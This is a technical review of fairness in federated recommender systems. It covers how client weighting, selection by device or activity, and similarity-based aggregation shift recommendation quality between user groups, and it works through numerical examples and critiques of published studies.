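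Weighting by interactions is better when the groups want the same thing. Suppose each interaction is a noisy reading of one common best value. A phone with 100 interactions then gives a more precise estimate than a phone with 50, and weighting by interactions makes the combined estimate as precise as possible. In the example, equal weights would raise the variance of the estimate by about 10%. That increase is small enough to accept if there is a real chance that the groups differ.

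Equal total weights split the loss from sharing evenly but don't remove it. Each group loses $d^2/4$, whereas a group with enough data to train alone would lose almost nothing.

### What private user embeddings can absorb

A real recommender is more flexible than a model with one shared number, because each phone also has its own private user embedding. How much this helps depends on how many numbers each film embedding has.

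Suppose that people in group A differ in how much they like action films, people in group B differ in how much they like old films, and a film's age is unrelated to how much action it has. If each film embedding has only one number, it can describe the film's action or its age. When tastes are equally strong in both groups, the best weighted fit describes the trait that matters to the group with more total weight. If A has 70% of the weight and B has 30%, the number describes action, and the model can't represent the preferences of anyone in B, whatever their private embedding. The result is the same at 51% and 49%. If each film embedding has two numbers, it can describe both traits, and both groups can get good recommendations at any weights above zero.

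So private embeddings can remove the harm completely or make it worse than in the one-number model, where B got a compromise. Ding and colleagues use embeddings of 32 numbers in their experiments, and tastes in film probably vary in more ways than that. The model will usually capture the tastes that a small group shares with others and miss the ones peculiar to it. This kind of model also learns the most heavily weighted patterns first, so if training stops early, the group with less weight can get worse recommendations even when the embeddings are large enough to represent everyone's tastes.

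### Why the server doesn't need to know the group

A group's total weight depends on its size and on the average of whatever feature sets the weights. If group $g$ has $N_g$ users whose feature averages $m_g$, then

$$W_g = \frac{N_g\, m_g}{\sum_h N_h\, m_h}$$

A feature can be a strong proxy for a group even if it is a poor predictor of any one person's membership, because only the group average matters. Suppose 500 women average 80 ratings and 500 men average 120, with a standard deviation of 150 within each group. Gender then explains less than 2% of the variation in rating counts, so a user's count is a poor predictor of their gender. But weighting by ratings gives the women only 40% of the weight, and if their preferences differ from the men's, the one-number model has a loss of 0.36 for women and 0.16 for men.

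Kaur and colleagues cite a case from job recommendation in which LinkedIn's system disadvantaged women because men search for jobs more often, which made activity a proxy for gender. A federated server would have difficulty noticing this kind of harm because it usually can't see protected attributes or what happens to users after training. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 121 papers, lists this limited visibility as one of the field's basic problems.

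A proxy can also favour a small group. If the 300 users in B had averaged 233 interactions instead of 50, weighting by interactions would have given the two groups equal shares, and equal weights per user would have given B a smaller share. Equal weights make $m_g$ the same for every group, which removes the effect of the proxy but not the effect of size. In the MovieLens 1M ratings, where Kaur and colleagues count 1,709 women and 4,331 men, women would still get 28% of the weight, and users under 18 would get about 3.5%.

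Outside federated learning, some methods give inactive users more weight rather than less. *A Simple yet Effective Negative Sampling Plugin for Constructing Positive Sample Pairs* (2026) does this on the grounds that inactive users' preferences are harder to learn from so few interactions.

### How a gap can grow by itself

People who get poor recommendations may use the service less. If the system weights clients by their number of interactions, this reduces their group's influence on the next model.

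Suppose each user's interactions fall every year by a fraction equal to half the user's loss, so that a loss of 0.68 means a 34% drop. In the example, B's share of the weight falls from 18% to 13%, 8% and then 5% over three years, and its loss rises from 0.68 to 0.90. The gap also grows when the groups start out nearly equal. If they start with 51% and 49% of the interactions, their losses are 0.24 and 0.26, a difference hardly anyone would call unfair. After ten years, their shares are 62% and 38%, and their losses are 0.14 and 0.39.

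*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) describes this loop for machine learning in general. Users with higher loss are less likely to stay, so a badly served group shrinks, and repeatedly minimising average loss can make an initially fair model unfair. Weighting users equally would stop the loop if badly served users only used the service less, because their number of interactions would no longer affect their weight, but not if they left.

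Equal shares per group hold the proportions steady in this example, since both groups have a loss of 0.25 and shrink at the same rate. This works only because people leave in response to loss. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows that a fairness rule keeps groups represented when it equalises whatever makes users leave, and that equalising something else can let one group dwindle. People also leave film services because of prices and catalogues, which no choice of client weights will fix.

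### Are equal weights already fair?

An early result suggested that federated recommenders have little unfairness between user groups. In *Fairness-aware Federated Matrix Factorization*, which introduced F2MF, Liu, Ge and colleagues (2022) trained matrix factorisation both centrally and with federated learning, on MovieLens 1M and on Amazon film reviews. They grouped users by activity (the most active 20% against the rest) and, for MovieLens, also by gender and by five age bands. The gaps between groups were usually far smaller with federated training than with centralised training, and were close to zero on every dataset. Liu and colleagues attribute this to FedAvg's equal weights, which they say balance performance across users and so reduce the differences between groups.

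This explanation is doubtful, because the centralised model in the comparison also adds up the loss user by user. Both versions aim at the same total, so equal weighting can't explain the difference between them. The federated version was also less accurate. Liu and colleagues measured the gap in BPR loss, which is low when the model scores an item the user chose above one they didn't. A model that has learned nothing scores all items about the same, so every user has a loss of about 0.69 and the gap is about zero. Liu and colleagues trained each model until its ranking quality on validation data stopped improving, so their models had learned something. Even so, a smaller gap combined with lower accuracy is consistent with levelling down.

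Ding and colleagues later trained plain federated matrix factorisation, with no fairness correction, and compared the results for men and women. The gap in hit rate at 10 was 0.0429 on MovieLens 1M, 0.0564 on Foursquare check-ins from New York and 0.0128 on MovieLens 100K. On MovieLens 1M, men got better recommendations, and the gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. The other two datasets have fewer than a thousand users each, which puts the standard error at around 0.03, so either gap could be chance, even the Foursquare one, which is the largest of the three. On MovieLens 100K, women had a slightly higher NDCG than men (0.2072 against 0.2061) despite their small share of the weight.

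Kaur and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion to Liu and colleagues. They report that bias in their federated baseline "significantly exceeds" that of centralised matrix factorisation, and they blame averaging at the server. But their server averages each film's updates equally over the phones that sent one, so the equal weights given as the explanation for low bias in Liu and colleagues' paper were also part of the setup that produced high bias in this one. Another difference from central training is that the phones send updates for two made-up ratings for every real one, to hide what their owners watched.

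The paper's figures by age are less reliable. On MovieLens 1M, users under 18 had a rating error of 1.01, against 0.89 for adults. On MovieLens 100K, the paper describes a similar trend but reports errors of 0.88 for under-18s and 0.96 for adults. Either someone swapped the two numbers or the under-18s had the lower error, which could easily happen in a group of only 54 users.

The gender gaps that these papers report for MovieLens 1M show how little the setups have in common:

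| Work | Federated model | Test data | Score compared | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Matrix factorisation, one training step per round | Last 10% of each history | BPR loss | Close to zero |
| Ding and colleagues | Matrix factorisation, three passes over the data per round | One hidden item per user | Hit rate at 10 | 0.0429 |
| Kaur and colleagues | Matrix factorisation with made-up ratings | 20% of ratings | Root mean squared error | 0.028 |
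| *No prejudice! Fair Federated Graph Neural Networks for Personalized Recommendation* | Matrix factorisation | Last 10% of each history | Mean squared error | 0.2441 |
| The same | Graph network | Last 10% of each history | Mean squared error | 0.0420 |

The scores are on different scales, so the numbers in the last column aren't comparable except for the bottom two.

### Why the studies disagree

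Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of score. *No prejudice!* uses F2MF with its correction switched off, which makes it plain federated matrix factorisation. Liu and colleagues found near-zero gaps for this model, but *No prejudice!* reports a gap of 0.88 between active and inactive users on MovieLens 1M, measured by squared error on predicted ratings. When Liu and colleagues narrowed the gap in loss between active and inactive users, some gaps in recall also narrowed, but gaps in other ranking scores widened.

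How researchers split the data matters most when groups differ in activity. If the test set is the last 10% of each history, Ana, with 400 ratings, has 40 test films and Chloe, with 20, has two. A list of ten can contain at most a quarter of Ana's test films, so her recall at 10 can't exceed 0.25, while Chloe's can reach 1. But Ana's hit rate will tend to be higher, because any of 40 films can count as a hit. The same lists could therefore favour light users on recall and heavy users on hit rate. Hiding one item per user, as Ding and colleagues did, removes this effect. It also makes each person's score a single yes or no, which is why the gaps between groups are noisy in small datasets.

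Ding and colleagues' phones also train for three passes over their data per round, while Liu and colleagues' phones take a single step. With three passes, longer histories mean more training steps, so heavy users regain some of the influence they lose under equal weights.

The size of the gap also depends on the type of model. A graph network builds a user's representation partly from other people who watched the same films, so data from people with longer histories can help someone with a short one. In *No prejudice!*, switching from matrix factorisation to a graph network, with no fairness correction in either, cut the activity gap on MovieLens 1M from 0.88 to 0.07 and slightly improved overall accuracy. On the Amazon data, it cut the gap from 2.54 to 0.02 but raised the overall error from 1.10 to 1.19. A gap measured in one recommender is therefore a poor guide to the gap in another.

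None of these experiments changes only the weights. Michieli and Ozay did that in *Are All Users Treated Fairly in Federated Learning Systems?*, though on images and text instead of recommendations. They trained the same models with data-size weights and with equal weights, which they call FairAvg. With ten clients per round, equal weights gave 78.9% accuracy on a synthetic dataset, compared with 70.6% for data-size weights. Equal weights were also 0.2 points more accurate on handwritten digits, but 0.2 to 0.8 points less accurate on the other three datasets. With two clients per round, equal weights were more accurate on four datasets and tied on the fifth.

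The synthetic dataset has 30 clients with very unequal amounts of data, so a few of them dominate the average under data-size weights, and each client sees at most four of the ten classes. Equal weights did worst, relative to data-size weights, where clients held more varied data. So equal weights gained the most where the one-number model predicts the most harm, when data-size weights are unequal and clients are very different. But Michieli and Ozay report the accuracy of the combined model and not the gap between groups of clients, so their experiment shows that equal weights need not reduce accuracy much, without showing which groups benefit.

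*FedCIA* (2025), which assigns one user to each client, finds that weighting clients by data size works better than training on each client alone, but worse than methods that give each user a more personalized model.

### Light users and small platforms

In *FedCGR*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) report results by user activity. They trained a recommender across Amazon product categories, with each category as one client. The system turns an item's title, category and description into a short code, so clients can share a vocabulary of items without sharing anyone's purchases. They split test users into cold (at most seven training interactions), warm (8 to 15) and active (16 or more). When Grocery and Beauty trained together, 45% of test users were cold, 28% warm and 27% active, so cold users supplied at most about a third of these users' training interactions.

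The text-based codes helped cold users most. For these users, FedCGR beat a similar recommender that used more standard averaging, even with FedCGR's purchase-pattern component removed. Adding that component helped more as activity rose, because the patterns are more reliable for people with long histories. Such an improvement can raise quality for everyone and still widen the gap between light and heavy users. These results aren't evidence about client weights, because the server weights whole categories and a cold user's influence depends on the training inside each category.

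Averaging can make recommendations less accurate when clients differ. In FedCGR, replacing the personalised averaging, and the private parts of the model that go with it, with plain data-size averaging cut NDCG by 8% for Food and Kitchen, two closely related categories, and by 14% for a mix of Grocery, Kitchen, Beauty and Sports. Those four categories each have between 22% and 28% of the data, so unequal weights can't explain much of the loss. It looks more like the even split in the one-number model, where the compromise makes the result worse for everybody. Some clients would have done better training alone. In all six combinations of categories that Liu, Lv and colleagues tested, SASRec, a common model for predicting a user's next item, had a lower average hit rate after federated training than when each category trained alone.

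*LLM-based Federated Recommendation* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a language model to recommend video games and short videos, with five clients representing platforms. It compares central training, FedAvg weighted by data size, and its own method, PPLR. PPLR combines the other clients' updates differently for each client, giving more weight to similar clients. Clients with a high loss learn from their own data for longer before they take much from the others. The paper reports recall at 10 for each client and defines imbalance as the best client's score minus the worst, divided by the worst.

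| Dataset and training | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Client 4 | Client 5 | Best minus worst | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games, central | 0.0227 | 0.0338 | 0.0144 | 0.0163 | 0.0153 | 0.0194 | 1.35 |
| Games, FedAvg | 0.0157 | 0.0208 | 0.0235 | 0.0085 | 0.0127 | 0.0150 | 1.76 |
| Games, PPLR | 0.0171 | 0.0211 | 0.0163 | 0.0136 | 0.0152 | 0.0075 | 0.55 |
| Videos, central | 0.0148 | 0.0275 | 0.0059 | 0.0050 | 0.0031 | 0.0244 | 7.87 |
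| Videos, FedAvg | 0.0010 | 0.0047 | 0.0017 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0046 | 46.00 |
| Videos, PPLR | 0.0170 | 0.0120 | 0.0066 | 0.0042 | 0.0062 | 0.0128 | 3.05 |

(Zhao and colleagues print 4.50 for central training on videos, but that takes client 4 as the worst. Client 5 scored lower, which makes it 7.87.)

Nearly every client had lower recall under FedAvg than under central training. The worst client's recall fell from 0.0144 to 0.0085 on games and from 0.0031 to 0.0001 on videos. The exception was client 3 on games, which gained more than 60%. Because recall was lower overall, the gap between the best and worst clients shrank on both datasets, so federated training looks fairer by the kind of measure that Liu and colleagues used for F2MF.

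The imbalance score reflects this but exaggerates it, because dividing by a number close to zero can produce almost any value. The score of 46 for videos is mostly due to a recommender that had stopped working for anyone. PPLR did much better than FedAvg for the worst client on both datasets, although central training was still slightly better for that client on games.

Zhao and colleagues made their platforms by clustering users with similar tastes, which probably makes the clients' preferences differ more than those of real competing services. Taik and colleagues found that most papers on fairness in federated learning also split an existing central dataset into artificial clients, and that fewer than 10% tested their methods on data from the domain they were meant for.

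## Who loses when clients are selected by device, activity or expected contribution?

A server can give the same weight to every update it receives and still favour some users, because it also decides which phones send updates. A user's influence over many rounds is roughly the chance of selection $\pi_u$ times the weight $w_u$, so halving either one roughly halves that influence.

In the one-number model, 700 users in group A want dubbed films and 300 in group B want subtitled ones. Suppose the server weights everyone equally but selects B's phones half as often as A's, perhaps because they are older. B's share of the influence falls from 30% to 18%, and its loss rises from 0.49 to 0.68. Weighting by interactions did the same damage, but here checking the averaging rule would not reveal the problem, because the weights are equal.

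### Dividing by the chance of selection

The server can correct for unequal selection by dividing each update by the phone's chance of being selected. If Ana's phone takes part in half of all rounds and Chloe's in one in 20, the server doubles Ana's updates and multiplies Chloe's by 20. Over many rounds, each then has the influence that her weight alone would give her.

The price is noise. If $\Delta_u$ is again the change that a phone computes, the variance of its corrected contribution is

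$$w_u^2\,\Delta_u^2\;\frac{1-\pi_u}{\pi_u}$$

The last factor is 1 for Ana and 19 for Chloe. Chloe's phone contributes nothing for 19 rounds on average, and then its update gets 20 times the weight of a normal one. An operator can cap the multiplier, but that brings back part of the imbalance.

The server also has to know each phone's chance of being selected. It knows this if it draws phones at random from a list, but often the chance depends on when people charge their phones or how fast the phones are. Many operators use over-selection, inviting more phones than the round needs and ignoring the slowest. No rule excludes old phones, but they finish last more often, and nobody has recorded how much this lowers their chance of being included.

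A multiplier cannot help a phone that the server never selects, such as one with too little memory to qualify. If the server leaves out group B entirely, B's loss rises from 0.49 to 1 and A's falls from 0.09 to 0. The average loss over all users rises only from 0.21 to 0.30, because A's improvement offsets much of B's increase.

### Leaving out low-end phones

A low-end phone can take two to six times as long as a high-end one to train the same model, so leaving out slow phones is an easy way to speed up a round. In *Towards Fair Federated Recommendation Learning*, Maeng, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied how this affects the owners of slow phones. The researchers, who worked at Meta, chose one feature that matters for recommendations in a system with billions of users, something like a preference for certain products, and compared how often its ten most common values occurred in each device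 tier. One value occurred mostly on low-end phones, and another was common on mid-range and high-end phones but scarce on low-end ones. Earlier simulations had assigned devices to users at random, which gives every tier the same tastes and so removes most of the harm that leaving out slow phones could cause.

They then trained a model on similar real data, with and without the low-end devices. Leaving those devices out lowered accuracy 17.6 times as much for their users as for the average user. The ratio doesn't show whether the loss was large. But if the average is taken over users, and more than about 6% of them have low-end phones, the other users must have gained accuracy on average, as group A does in the one-number model.

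Public datasets don't record which phones people use, so Maeng and colleagues built a simulator, RF2, to study the problem by assigning users to three device tiers. For each item, from most to least popular, RF2 draws three random shares that add up to 1, one per tier, and uses them to divide up the users who clicked the item and have no tier yet. The largest share always goes to the tier with the fewest users so far, which keeps the tiers about the same size. The shares come from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ controls how uneven they are. At $\alpha = 5000$, each tier gets about a third of the users who clicked an item, and at $\alpha = 0.005$, nearly all of them go to one tier.

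Their fairness measure is the maximum difference in accuracy change, or MDAC. If $\beta_t$ is the accuracy for tier $t$ when all devices take part normally, and $\beta'_t$ the accuracy under some rule for saving time or bandwidth, then

$$c_t = \frac{\beta'_t - \beta_t}{\beta_t}, \qquad \text{MDAC} = \max_{s,t}\,|c_s - c_t|$$

If a rule lowers accuracy by 10% on low-end devices, doesn't change it on mid-range devices and raises it by 5% on high-end devices, its MDAC is 15%. MDAC only compares changes in accuracy, so a rule that preserves an existing gap between tiers gets a perfect score of 0, and a rule that helps only the worst-served tier gets a bad score.

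RF2's main test used 26 million ad impressions from the shopping site Taobao and two recommendation models, Meta's DLRM and Alibaba's DIN. Leaving out low-end phones gave DLRM an MDAC of 1.84% when device tiers were random and 29% when they were strongly skewed. For DIN, the figures were 1.06% and 43.7%.

These gaps probably reflect gains for some tiers as well as losses for others. Accuracy here is AUC, the chance that the model scores an ad someone clicked above one they didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. DLRM's AUC with all devices was 0.597, and a fall to 0.5 would be a drop of only 16%. If the tiers started near 0.597, a 29% gap means that other tiers improved or that the model was worse than guessing for low-end users, which can happen if it learns preferences opposite to theirs.

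The effects were far smaller on MovieLens than on Taobao. Averaged over the study's 14 time-saving set-ups, DLRM's MDAC at the strongest skew was 0.64% on MovieLens and 6.67% on Taobao. Maeng and colleagues suggest this is because people agree more about which films are good than about which ads to click. Much of the research on fairness in federated recommenders uses MovieLens, so it may understate the harm that device rules cause elsewhere.

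### The most accurate rule was not the fairest

Operators can also keep weak phones in training and give them less to do. One way is to round the numbers that a phone uploads so that they take up fewer bits. With DLRM on Taobao and fairly strong skew ($\alpha = 0.05$), the results were:

| Rule | Change in overall AUC | MDAC |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out low-end phones | −1.26% | 22.4% |
| Round to 4 bits on low-end phones, 8 on mid-range, 32 on high-end | −2.64% | 4.59% |
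| Round to 2 bits on low-end phones, 4 on mid-range, 32 on high-end | −5.79% | 9.3% |

Leaving out low-end phones gave the highest overall accuracy but was the least fair of the three rules. Rounding was fairer partly because it reduced accuracy more for mid-range and high-end users than for low-end users. Users never interact with most items, so the true change for those items is zero, but coarse rounding turns some of those zeros into small random changes that spread to everyone.

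Storing the sign of each number separately lets the phone represent zero better, which made the 4-bit version 2.8 to 4 times fairer. With random tiers, that version had an MDAC of 0.044%, and a rule that gives weaker phones a smaller neural network had one of 0.045%. With the strongest skew, the MDAC was 0.78% for the 4-bit version and 24.62% for the smaller-network rule. So taking part in training does not protect low-end users if their phones train a much weaker model, and a test with random tiers can't show this difference between the two methods.

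Desai, Meisburger and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous federated collaborative filtering using FAIR*, propose compressing the table of item embeddings to fit each phone's memory, so that every device can take part. Their convergence proof covers only devices with equal capacity, so it leaves out devices with different capacities, the case that matters most for fairness.

### A test with real phones

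The closest test since RF2 uses real device tiers but a different task, predicting where a person will go next. *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction* (Zanella, Delgado de Santos and colleagues, 2026) uses two weeks of mobile network records from 53,253 phones in a European capital. It sorts 178 phone models into three tiers by age, price and processor speed. People with high-tier phones moved around more, and their movements were less predictable.

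Low-tier phones made up 22% of the total but supplied only about a sixth of the data, because their owners' trips generated fewer records. Three servers each trained a model on a share of the phones, and a central server averaged the three models, weighted by data. Fairness here is how weakly the size of the prediction error is related to a phone's tier. The last column of the table gives the change relative to the natural mix of phones with ordinary averaging.

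| Phones in training | Mean error | Median error | Change in fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mix | 737 m | 308 m | |
| No low-tier phones | 738 m | 314 m | −16.2% |
| Equal numbers from each tier | 731 m | 313 m | +34.5% |
| Natural mix, with FedProx | 730 m | 299 m | +21.5% |
| Equal numbers, with FedProx | 726 m | 313 m | +19.9% |

FedProx penalises each server for moving far from the shared model during local training and needs no information about devices. Leaving out low-tier phones hardly changed the mean error but made the results less fair, as in RF2. It also widened the gap between mid-tier and high-tier users, although both groups still took part. Mid-tier users' movements lie between those of the other two tiers, so the exclusion probably removed data that resembled their own.

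Combining equal numbers with FedProx gave a smaller improvement than either did alone. That is odd if both address the same problem, and it suggests that differences of about ten points may be noise. Even with equal numbers, low-tier phones would have supplied only about a quarter of the data, so they would not have had equal weight.

In one wealthy capital, Zanella and colleagues matched each phone's probable home to official statistics and found that low-tier phones were more common in deprived areas. The difference was small, as the cumulative distributions of deprivation for any two tiers were never more than about five percentage points apart. Leaving out cheap phones there would therefore exclude poorer neighbourhoods only slightly more than others. This may not hold elsewhere, because high-tier phones made up 48.5% of the sample, against 16.2% in the operator's national records from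 2022.

### Drawing from clusters of similar users

Clients can also be selected by their users' tastes. Muhammad, Wang and colleagues (2020) introduced FedFast, which sorts users into clusters and selects the same number from each. It forms the first clusters from summary statistics of users' histories and later ones from user embeddings, so the server has to see the embeddings. *Personalized Federated Recommendation via Joint Representation Learning, User Clustering, and Model Adaptation* (Luo, Xiao and Song, 2022) describes PerFedRec, which also clusters users by embedding but selects from each cluster in proportion to its size.

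If the server selects $m$ of $n$ users from $p$ clusters, a user in cluster $c$ has a chance of $m/(p\,|c|)$ under FedFast and $m/n$ under PerFedRec. With 1,000 users, four clusters and 40 phones per round, this gives:

| Users in cluster | FedFast: phones per round | FedFast: chance per user | PerFedRec: phones per round | PerFedRec: chance per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 10 | 1.7% | 24 | 4% |
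| 250 | 10 | 4% | 10 | 4% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 4 | 4% |
| 50 | 10 | 20% | 2 | 4% |

Under FedFast, someone in the smallest cluster is 12 times as likely to take part as someone in the largest. If the server then weighted the selected phones equally, the smallest cluster would have 25% of the influence instead of 5%. If the 50 people in the smallest cluster want subtitled films and everyone else wants dubbed ones, their loss in the one-number model is 0.90 under PerFedRec and 0.56 under FedFast. Everyone else's loss rises from 0.003 to 0.06, and the average over all users from 0.05 to 0.09.

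Drawing from the clusters in turn divides the work of training evenly among clusters but unevenly among users. Phones in the smallest cluster train 12 times as often as those in the largest and use correspondingly more battery and data. Muhammad and colleagues nevertheless call the result a "fair sample" and say that it spreads the work evenly over users. Equal draws also help small clusters, which may not be the groups that matter for fairness. Women, for example, would gain nothing if they made up the same share of each of the four clusters.

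PerFedRec's rule gives each user the same chance as plain random selection, but rounding can exclude very small clusters. In one of its experiments, the server selected 128 of 7,650 Kindle readers per round, so a cluster of fewer than 60 people had a proportional share of less than one place. If the server rounds that share down to zero, those people never take part, and if it rounds up to one, they take part more often than everyone else.

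Limited client availability weakens FedFast's rule in practice. *FedFNN* (Fabbri, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues that a server can't count on reaching users from every cluster in each round, and that outside factors such as connection quality would decide who trains. If 5% of phones are available at any moment, the 50-person cluster can supply two or three clients, close to its proportional share, instead of ten. The paper adds that users may not fall into distinct clusters at all.

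The experiments don't show whether either rule helps people in small clusters. On MovieLens 100K, FedFast raised the hit rate from 0.79 to 0.89, but nearly all of the gain came from its way of combining updates, and adding only its selection rule to FedAvg changed almost nothing. Muhammad and colleagues think ordinary averaging loses the benefit. Alternatively, the clusters may have been about the same size, which would make equal draws nearly the same as random selection. Removing the clusters from PerFedRec lowered its hit rate on the same data from 0.612 to 0.610. Luo and colleagues report only averages over all users, which could hide a large change for 50 people.

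Kaur and colleagues select 35% of clients at random each round and give a theoretical argument for doing so. They prove that a random sample contains about the same number of users from each taste cluster, but the proof assumes that the clusters are equally large. When they aren't, a cluster with 5% of the users gets about 5% of the places.

A server can draw equally from clusters and still give every user the same influence by weighting each selected phone by the number of users it stands for. Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) do this for federated learning in general in *Emulating Full Participation*. Their server matches every client to the selected client whose changes are most similar, then counts how many clients each selected one represents. In the example, a phone from the largest cluster would stand for 60 users and one from the smallest for five, and weighting by these numbers is the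 same as dividing by the chance of selection. They combine the matching with a requirement that clients with similar data take part about equally often, because they found that the requirement alone could lead the server to pick everyone from one cluster and ignore another.

### Selecting by loss or contribution

Some servers prefer clients with a high training loss, because the model has the most left to learn from them. This can help a badly served group. If the film service selects users with probability proportional to their current loss, B's phones take part more often at first, and B's loss falls until the system settles with B at 43% of the influence instead of 30%. B's loss is then 0.32, compared with 0.49 under random selection, but A's is 0.18 instead of 0.09. A's higher loss fits the warning by Li, Miao and colleagues that loss-based selection biases predictions for clients who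 rarely take part.

But a high loss can also mean that someone's behaviour is hard for any model to predict. Suppose the people in A rate films erratically, which adds 0.5 to their loss regardless of the model. The server then keeps choosing them, and B's share settles at 28%, slightly below its share under random selection. *A Multi-Armed Bandit-Based Participant Selection Method for Federated Recommendation Systems* (2025) raises a similar concern that persistently oversampling unusual clients can bias and destabilise training.

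Other rules estimate how useful each client is. The simplest measure is the amount of data, which counts activity twice if the server also weights by data. FedGST uses influence functions, which estimate how a client's data affects the trained model, and DistVAE combines a client's contribution with its computing power, as Li, Qin and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Systematic Survey on Federated Sequential Recommendation*. DistVAE thereby favours people who are active and own good phones. (Other rules choose clients in order to refresh items that have gone without updates, which mainly affects the items.)

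Usefulness also depends on whom the server is trying to help. Suppose the shared number starts at 0.5, halfway between the groups, and the server scores clients by how much their updates reduce the average loss over all users. Every update from A reduces that loss and every update from B raises it, so the server selects only clients from A until the number falls to 0.3. The number would also reach 0.3 with random selection, but a server that fixed its scores early would keep excluding B.

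### Is it fair to select useful clients more often?

Two methods that select clients by such criteria are also presented as fair, but in different senses. CF-FedSR, which shares several authors with PerFedRec, adapts client selection during training, samples similar clients in proportion and adjusts the averaging weights for imbalances in data and performance. Its fairness concerns how evenly the model performs across clients, and Kaur and colleagues point out that it does not address demographic bias. The results that Li, Qin and colleagues cite for it are averages. On Amazon beauty products, it raised the hit rate by 8.9% over FedAvg and needed about 11% fewer rounds.

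*Fairness-aware federated recommender design with heterogeneous privacy budgets* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FFRec, which defines client selection as fair when clients with higher utility have more opportunities to participate. Clients add random noise to their updates to protect their privacy, and each chooses a privacy budget, with a smaller budget meaning more noise. The server considers each client's number of data points, the expected harm from its noise and how often it has taken part before. Finding the best set of clients is computationally intractable, so FFRec uses an approximation that guarantees at least 39% of the best possible score.

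Hu and colleagues worry about free-riders, people who set such a small privacy budget that their updates are useless while they benefit from a model trained by others. Under a common method, a budget ten times smaller means noise with 100 times the variance. If ten phones out of 100 choose such a budget and the server weights all phones equally, the noise in the average has about ten times the variance it would have without those ten phones. Selecting them less often improves the model for the other 90. It also seems unfair for some people to bear all the privacy risk for a benefit that everyone shares.

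But taking part mostly burdens users, who give up battery, data and privacy, while the reward is the finished model. A free-rider whom the server selects less often does even less work and still receives that model. If free-riders share the majority's taste, they lose almost nothing. Users who want strong privacy and have unusual tastes do lose, because the model moves away from what they like. Some may have good reasons for their privacy settings, such as not wanting anyone to infer their religion or sexuality from what they watch. FFRec's preference for clients with more data adds to the problem, since Chloe would rank below Ana even if both chose the same budget.

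Like collaborative fairness in general, this usage suits companies better than individuals. The same concern about noise could justify giving individual users' noisy updates less weight, without calling the result fair to those users. Hu and colleagues report that FFRec improves fairness by 10.3% to 38.5% on MovieLens and Netflix data while keeping accuracy high. If they measured fairness by their own definition, that figure rises when useful clients take part more often, and it could rise even if recommendations for light or privacy-conscious users got worse.

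## Does giving more weight to similar users help small groups?

Giving similar users more weight should help a small group, because its members no longer have to share one model with a majority that has different preferences. But the benefit shrinks as the group gets smaller, and the recent papers that propose such weights don't report how well the weights work for particular groups of users.

### Turning similarity into weights

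The softmax formula that turns similarity scores into a personal mix for each user can include a temperature $\tau$, as it does in *FedHUR*. The lower the temperature, the more strongly the weights favour similar clients. For target client $k$ and similarity scores $r_{k,j}$,

$$\alpha_{k,j} = \frac{\exp(r_{k,j}/\tau)}{\sum_m \exp(r_{k,m}/\tau)}$$

Suppose the server is mixing ten uploads for one user. Three come from clients like that user, with a similarity of 0.9, and seven from unlike clients, with a similarity of 0.5. At temperature 1, the three similar clients get 39% of the weight, somewhat more than the 30% they would get from equal weights. At temperature 0.1, they get 96%.

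The drawback of giving more weight to similar users is that the mix draws on less data. A common measure of this is the effective number of contributors, $1/\sum_j \alpha_{k,j}^2$, which is 10 when ten clients count equally and 1 when a single client has all the weight. It is about 9.6 at temperature 1 and 3.3 at temperature 0.1.

The one-number model shows what this trade does to the two groups. Let the three similar clients want subtitled films (a best value of 1) and the other seven want dubbed ones (0). Each upload is the client's best value plus an independent random error with variance 1, because no phone has enough data to find its best value exactly. The target user's expected loss is then

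$$\Big(\sum_{j\ \text{unlike}} \alpha_{k,j}\Big)^2 + \sum_j \alpha_{k,j}^2$$

The first term measures the harm from other people's tastes, and the second measures the noise. A user in the larger group has seven similar clients and three dissimilar ones.

| Weights | Weight on the three similar clients | Effective contributors | Loss, small group | Loss, large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 30% | 10 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
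| Temperature 1 | 39% | 9.6 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Temperature 0.3 | 62% | 6.7 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Temperature 0.1 | 96% | 3.3 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

Similarity weights help both groups here, but they help the small one more. The gap between them falls from 0.40 with equal weights to about 0.16 at temperature 0.3. Some gap remains because users in the small group have fewer similar people to learn from, which no choice of weights can change. With noisier uploads (variance 4), the small group's loss at temperature 0.1 is 1.23, worse than the 0.89 it would have with equal weights.

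### Very small groups

A softmax gives every client some weight, so many dissimilar clients can together outweigh a few similar ones. With the same scores and a temperature of 0.1, members of a group with 30% of the users get 96% of their mix from their own group. That share falls to 74% for a group with 5% of the users and 36% for a group with 1%. A lower temperature would fix this for the smallest group but give everyone else a noisier model than they need.

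The example also assumes that the server's similarity scores are correct, but the server computes them from the same noisy uploads. Suppose it scores one dissimilar client as similar and one similar client as dissimilar. At temperature 0.1, these two errors add 0.12 to the loss of a user in the small group and 0.02 to the loss of a user in the large group. The increase is larger in the small group because a user there has only three matches.

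### How recent methods choose the weights

Some methods avoid the softmax. FedEM, the method in *Breaking the Aggregation Bottleneck in Federated Recommendation*, chooses weights that stay close to two targets at once, each client's share of the data and its similarity to the target client. With $p_v$ for the data share and $Q_u$ for client $u$'s table of item embeddings, it minimises

$$\sum_v \Big[(w_{uv} - p_v)^2 + \alpha\,(w_{uv} - \sigma_{uv})^2\Big], \qquad \sigma_{uv} = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert Q_u - Q_v \rVert^2}$$

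The best results came with $\alpha$ near 1. If the weights must add up to 1 and can't be negative, the three similar clients in the example get 72% of the weight. This rule can protect very small groups better than a softmax. With 1,000 clients, 50 of them similar, it gives those 50 all of the weight, provided the scores are as far apart as 0.9 and 0.5.

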